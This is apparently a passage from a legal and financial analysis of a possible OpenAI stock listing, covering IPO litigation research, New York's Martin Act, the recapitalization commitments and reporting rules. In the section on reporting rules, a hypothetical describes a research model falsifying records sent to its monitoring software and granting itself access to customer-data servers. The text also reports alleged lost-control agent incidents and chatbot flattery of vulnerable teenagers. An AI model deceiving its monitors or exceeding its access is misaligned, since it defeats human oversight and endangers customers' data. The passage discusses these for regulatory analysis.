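OpenAI also differs from SpaceX because ChatGPT is central to its business. An order that damaged Grok would not have affected most of SpaceX's business, because SpaceX earns money from rockets and satellites. At $250 billion, xAI was worth about a seventh of the $1.75 trillion valuation that SpaceX was seeking in April, although the comparison is rough because the two figures date from different months.

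Anthropic is suing in its dispute, and a win would remove a restriction on its business, while the best OpenAI can hope for is that the states drop their claims or lose. Investors could also judge Anthropic's chances by reading the court filings. New York's subpoena is secret, so OpenAI's investors would depend much more on what the company chose to tell them.

### Does legal risk lower the price of an IPO?

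Economists have mostly studied this question by looking at underpricing, the gap between a company's offering price and the higher price at which its shares start trading. In theory, underpricing works like insurance because the company gives up money on the day of the offering in return for a lower risk of being sued later. If a company sells shares for $85 that the market immediately values at $100, the price must fall by more than $15 before anyone who bought them has a loss to claim under Section 11.

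Seha Tinic tested this in *Anatomy of Initial Public Offerings of Common Stock* (1988) by comparing 70 offerings from 1923 to 1930, before Section 11 existed, with 134 from 1966 to 1971. The average early gain was about 5 per cent in the first group and 11 per cent in the second. That fits the theory, but the stock market changed in many other ways over those four decades.

In *IPO Underpricing and Insurance against Legal Liability* (1993), Philip Drake and Michael Vetsuypens found evidence against the idea that underpricing an IPO protects a company from lawsuits. They compared 93 companies that investors had sued over their IPOs with similar companies that had not been sued. Both groups had underpriced their shares by about the same amount.

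Michelle Lowry and Susan Shu (2002) offered an explanation in *Litigation Risk and IPO Underpricing*. Companies that expect lawsuits may offer larger discounts, and those discounts may then prevent some of the lawsuits. The two effects push in opposite directions, so a simple comparison can miss both. Lowry and Shu estimated them together for roughly 1,800 American IPOs from 1988 to 1995 and found support for each. Investors sued nearly 6 per cent of the companies over their offerings, and the payments averaged about 13 per cent of the money raised. For an $80 billion offering, those averages would give an expected cost of:

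0.06 × 0.13 × $80 billion = $624 million

This probably understates OpenAI's risk of being sued, since few companies in the sample were likely to have gone public while ten states were already suing them. It may overstate the likely payment, because a settlement of 13 per cent would exceed $10 billion, more than any American shareholder settlement to date.

In *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (2012), Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg used software to compare the wording of prospectuses from about 1,600 offerings between 1996 and 2005. Companies seemed to treat detailed disclosure and underpricing as alternative ways to protect themselves from lawsuits. Strong disclosure was associated with fewer lawsuits of every kind, but underpricing seemed to help only against Section 11 claims. Companies that disclose more may also be more careful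 in other ways, so disclosure might not fully explain why they were sued less.

Legal risk is unlikely to be the main reason for underpricing. Alexander Ljungqvist's survey of the research, *IPO Underpricing* (2007), notes that shares also tend to jump when they start trading in countries where investors rarely sue over IPOs, such as Finland and Japan.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a disclosed government investigation, and most of the companies they cover were tiny compared with OpenAI. Still, Hanley and Hoberg's results suggest that OpenAI should describe the investigation fully before it considers lowering its price to allow for lawsuits. On an $80 billion offering, each percentage point of discount would cost the company $800 million.

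## What state scrutiny would OpenAI face as a listed company?

Most of the state scrutiny that OpenAI would face as a listed company already applies to it. It has to comply with consumer protection law, state AI safety laws and the promises it made when it restructured in 2025, and New York can pursue it for misleading investors. A listing would add regular public reports, a share price that reacts to bad news, and many more shareholders who could complain or sue.

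### New York's securities fraud law

New York's Martin Act, passed in 1921, lets the state attorney general investigate and sue over securities fraud. The office can start an investigation without waiting for a complaint, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 352*. The Act covers the sale and promotion of shares "within or from this state", whether or not the company is listed. New York could therefore already investigate OpenAI's November fundraising, or at least the part that involved New York, where Coatue, one of the buyers, has its headquarters.

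The attorney general does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, as New York's highest court confirmed in 1988 in *State v Rachmani Corp*. A company therefore could not defend itself, as it might under Rule 10b-5, by showing that its executives had never seen a damning internal report. The state must still show that a misstatement or omission was material, under the "total mix" test that federal courts use, but it need not show that any investor relied on it.

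Criminal cases are harder to prove. One felony in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Business Law* requires that a person obtain property worth more than $250 through intentional fraud or a false statement made with intent to deceive.

The Act has produced large settlements. In 2002 New York used it against Merrill Lynch, whose analysts had privately disparaged shares they recommended to the public. Merrill paid $100 million. The following year, ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle similar complaints by state and federal regulators.

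The New York attorney general enforces the Martin Act and also served the June 2026 subpoena, so the office could examine both how ChatGPT affects consumers and what OpenAI tells investors. The same internal document might support both cases. If tests showed that ChatGPT often mistook children for adults, the office could compare them with what OpenAI had told parents and shareholders. But none of the subpoena's reported headings covers investors, so the office would probably need a second subpoena. It may also have agreed to limit how it uses the documents it receives.

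### What federal law stops states from doing

In 1980, Massachusetts barred Apple from selling IPO shares to state residents because officials considered the shares too risky. Congress took that power away for nationally listed shares in 1996. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a state cannot set conditions on the prospectus for such shares, block their sale because the investment looks bad, or require the company to register them with the state. These limits also cover shares that will be listed once the sale is complete, so they would apply to OpenAI's IPO before trading begins.

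The same statute lets states investigate and sue over "fraud or deceit". New York could not insist on approving OpenAI's description of the investigation before the company sold shares, but it could sue if the description was misleading. A letter warning OpenAI's lawyers about a sentence might be enough to get it changed.

Delaware has slightly more freedom than other states because OpenAI's for-profit company is incorporated there. The federal limits on state control of shareholder reports and voting documents do not apply to the state where a company is incorporated. This exception does not cover the prospectus.

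A listing would remove a minor state power. States can require a company to file a notice and pay a fee when it sells shares privately under the most common federal exemption, but they cannot charge filing fees for nationally listed shares.

### How New York lost to ExxonMobil

New York sued ExxonMobil in 2018, alleging that the oil company had misled investors about how it planned for climate regulation. ExxonMobil had published an estimate of what governments' climate policies would cost, expressed as a price on carbon dioxide that would reach about $80 a ton in most rich countries by 2040. It evaluated individual projects using separate cost assumptions that it did not publish. The state argued that investors would think ExxonMobil was applying the public figures to its own projects, and so was better prepared than it was.

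Judge Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil after a twelve-day trial with eighteen witnesses, finding that the state had not proved a single material misstatement (Ostrager, 2019, *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*). Separate teams had prepared the two sets of figures for different purposes. There was no evidence that the reports at the centre of the case had moved the share price on release, or that analysts had paid attention to them. At the end of the trial, the state had dropped two other fraud claims that required proof of intent. Ostrager pointed out that it could not have won those either, since it had failed on the claims that did not require such proof.

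He wrote that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". A state bringing a similar case against OpenAI would face the same limit. It would need a specific statement to investors, proof that the statement was misleading, and a reason to think investors cared about it. Evidence that ChatGPT had harmed teenagers would not be enough.

That last part might be easier with OpenAI than it was with ExxonMobil. If a listed OpenAI's shares fell sharply when the truth about a safeguard came out, New York would have the kind of market evidence it lacked in 2019. But OpenAI could argue that two figures for the same safeguard measured different things, as ExxonMobil did.

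ExxonMobil won, but the investigation and pre-trial work lasted three and a half years, and the company had to hand over millions of pages and produce dozens of witnesses. The state then made many of its confidential planning documents public at the trial.

### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. It later proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, reviewed the plan because they supervise charities. OpenAI changed the plan, and in October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business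 through a special class of stock, Class N.

OpenAI had to make a number of commitments in return. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists several that would matter to shareholders:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
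- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement, contains most of the same commitments. It also requires OpenAI to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers, to report publicly on its progress at least once a year, and to make senior executives available to the attorney general's office every quarter. The commitment on teenagers overlaps with the subject of New York's subpoena, but it is so general that California would struggle to show a breach unless OpenAI had done almost nothing.

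#### Would a listing change these commitments?

The California agreement has no end date, and it can end only if both sides consent in writing, so it would still apply after an IPO. OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to its mission
- a significant reduction in the rights of the Class N stock
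- a move of either headquarters out of California

Preparing for a listing could require advance notice to California, even though the listing itself would not. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue most kinds of new stock that can vote in director elections. If OpenAI's bankers wanted ordinary shareholders to help choose the board, the nonprofit would have to give up its sole right to appoint directors, and California would have to be notified first.

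Delaware negotiated a vaguer right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". A listing could well qualify, especially if it came with new voting rules.

California also agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had not withheld important facts during the review, and it could try to reopen the deal if it found otherwise. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warned investors that a court or regulator might force the company to transfer more shares to the nonprofit. They belong to a coalition of critics that has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose such risks fully before it lists. They argued that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Delaware did hire an independent financial adviser, Moelis, to analyse the deal, but its announcement does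 not include Moelis's findings.

#### How strong is the nonprofit's control?

According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the final terms were much better than OpenAI's first proposal but had an obvious weakness because almost the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the company. Directors who are supposed to put the mission first in one meeting may have to consider profits in the next. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that advocates published a year after the deal, found that only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors did not also sit on the company's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second.

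Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit started with about 26 per cent of the shares. If it still had that stake, each share carried one vote, and it voted against a removal, the other shareholders would need:

66.7 ÷ 74 = 90 per cent of the remaining votes

If new share sales reduced the nonprofit's stake to 20 per cent, the figure would be 83 per cent. A public shareholder revolt would therefore be difficult, but less so as the nonprofit's stake shrank.

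The attorneys general of Delaware and California, the two states that know most about OpenAI's structure, have made new legal demands of it before it has any public shareholders. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware served an investigative subpoena after the break-in at Hugging Face. California's November lawsuit over the same incident names the nonprofit as well as the company.

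### Reports after the listing

A listed OpenAI would have to publish an annual report with audited accounts and a shorter report after each of the first three quarters. In its first year as a listed company, the annual report would generally be due 90 days after the financial year ended, and each quarterly report 45 days after the quarter ended. Its chief executive and finance chief would have to certify each report personally. The quarterly reports would cover new material lawsuits, important developments in existing ones, and material changes to the risk factors. State investigators could compare each report with the previous one and with the documents OpenAI had given them.

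Companies must report some events faster, on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The SEC's list of these events includes the departure of a director, a change of auditor and a material cybersecurity incident, but not a government subpoena. If Colorado subpoenaed OpenAI in July, the company could normally wait until its November report to mention it, or leave it out if it was immaterial. OpenAI would have less freedom to delay or omit the disclosure if it was selling shares at the time or if the subpoena made something it had said misleading. Stock exchanges also expect companies to publish material news promptly.

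The SEC has been considering letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, an idea President Trump backed in September 2025. It does not appear to have adopted the change by early December 2026. Under such a system, investors might not read about a January investigation in a regular report until August, rather than May. A separate SEC proposal would further reduce the information investors get by letting newly listed companies leave risk factors out of these reports for five years.

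A listing would also reveal more about executives' private interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to scrutinise his dealings before an IPO. Listed companies generally must disclose each year any transaction over $120,000 in which a director or senior executive has a material interest. Critics of Altman's deals now rely heavily on documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

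### One incident under three sets of rules

California and New York have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their main requirements apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with enormous amounts of computing power, so they cover OpenAI whether or not it is listed. These developers must publish a plan for managing the most serious risks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

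Suppose OpenAI lists in June 2027. On Monday 13 September, its engineers discover that a model doing internal research has sent false records to the monitoring software while giving itself access to servers holding customer data. Nobody had designed a test to provoke this behaviour. The engineers cut off the model's access within hours, and no one is hurt.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Date in this example | Who receives it |
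|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | 16 September | New York officials |
| Form 8-K | A cybersecurity incident that OpenAI judges material | Four business days after that judgement | 23 September, if it decides on the 17th | The public |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 28 September | California's emergency services office |
| Quarterly report | A material change in risks or lawsuits | 45 days after the quarter ends | 15 November | The public |

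OpenAI would first have to decide whether the false records were a critical safety incident. Most incidents covered by California's SB 53 involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's law largely follows these definitions. If OpenAI concluded that the false records did not make a catastrophe materially more likely, these laws might not require it to tell either state.

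The test under the securities rules is whether a reasonable investor would care. Business customers might cancel their contracts if they learned that a model had reached their data, even if there was never a danger of catastrophe. The SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents covers unauthorised events on a company's systems. That seems to include a model giving itself access, although the SEC probably had human hackers in mind when it wrote the rule.

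OpenAI could therefore have to report an incident to investors but not to the states, or the reverse. If it reported the incident to the states in confidence but decided that it was not material to investors, it would need to be sure of its reasons, because a shareholder who later saw the report might ask how an event that made a catastrophe more likely could have been unimportant to the company's value. Executives who knew about the incident should also avoid trading shares until OpenAI had decided whether it was material.

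California's lawsuit has already raised a similar problem. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. If a listed OpenAI had presented the lower number to investors as complete, it could face a claim for a misleading half-truth. The claim would be weaker if the other incidents were trivial. But California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state details of all the incidents it knew about, so outsiders cannot yet tell how serious they were.

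These AI laws have little to do with most of what New York asked about in June. Even if a chatbot's flattery badly hurts a depressed teenager, it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. The penalties are also small for a company of OpenAI's size. California's are up to $1 million per violation, and New York's are up to $1 million for a first violation. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring independent audits and shutdown controls, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

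### Lawsuits against the board

Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue its directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The standard, from the 1996 case *Caremark*, is hard to meet. Shareholders must show that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or consciously ignored warnings that the system produced. Any money the directors pay goes to the company, not to the shareholders who sued.

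Shareholders of private companies can bring these suits too. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court allowed a case to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, a privately held ice cream maker whose contaminated products were linked to three deaths. The board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. Two years later, a Delaware judge let shareholders of Boeing, a listed company, proceed with a suit against its directors over two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. That case settled for $237.5 million.

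OpenAI has a safety committee with real powers, so shareholders would struggle to show that it had no system for overseeing safety. They might do better arguing that directors ignored warnings. They could rely on the signs that the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI ignored or missed before the Hugging Face attack only if they proved that those signs had reached the board.

A listing would make another kind of suit much easier to bring. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance profit with its public purpose, but in a private company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares. At OpenAI's November valuation, that would be:

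0.02 × $1.25 trillion = $25 billion

Only the largest investors, such as Microsoft and SoftBank, could meet that requirement alone. Once the company is listed, shareholders need only $2 million in shares, individually or as a group. A small pension fund or a group of campaigners could afford that.

An investor who sued because the safety committee had blocked a profitable release would probably lose, since OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider profit in safety decisions. The same rule would help an investor who claimed that the board had allowed an unsafe release for the sake of profit.

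### Would public reports reduce suspicion?

A listing might make the states less suspicious of OpenAI, because they could read audited accounts and certified descriptions of its main risks without a subpoena. Preparing those reports might also improve the company. If executives had to sign a statement about the company's reporting controls every quarter, they would have a strong reason to make sure safety staff told them about serious incidents. Shareholders might also insist on better controls if each new incident cost them money.

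The record of other listed technology companies is less encouraging. Facebook and Google had been public for years when states investigated how they treated children and handled location data. Google was also listed when it kept the Google+ data fault secret. Public reports cover what matters to investors, and a company can hurt many people without much effect on its revenue. An annual report would probably not answer New York's questions about sycophancy unless the answers had a material effect on the business.

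Public reports could still help slightly, mainly by making it riskier for OpenAI to describe an incident differently to a regulator than to everyone else. They would also give the states more statements to challenge. It is hard to predict whether there would be more or fewer investigations, but their quality might improve.

### Could federal action limit the states?

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law to override state AI laws that conflict with national policy. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed such a federal law as of early December 2026.

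SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the obvious targets because they apply specifically to AI developers. If a court or Congress overrode them, OpenAI would no longer have to send California and New York its safety incident reports, but it would still have to report to investors whatever securities law required.

General consumer protection law is much safer from federal limits. The ban that the Senate rejected would have exempted laws that treat AI like other products, and the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations would also have let states keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws. The current federal efforts would therefore leave the main laws behind New York's investigation in place, and they are not aimed at the Martin Act or the states' supervision of charities.

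OpenAI could still invoke federal policy against particular demands. The December order told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules that force AI models to alter truthful answers. That would be hard to use in defence of a model that flatters users or encourages their delusions. OpenAI might have a stronger case against eight states' October request that courts stop it from developing self-improving models, because that would use general consumer law to decide which AI systems a company may build.

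Federal officials are also investigating OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. OpenAI could face similar questions from federal and state officials at the same time.
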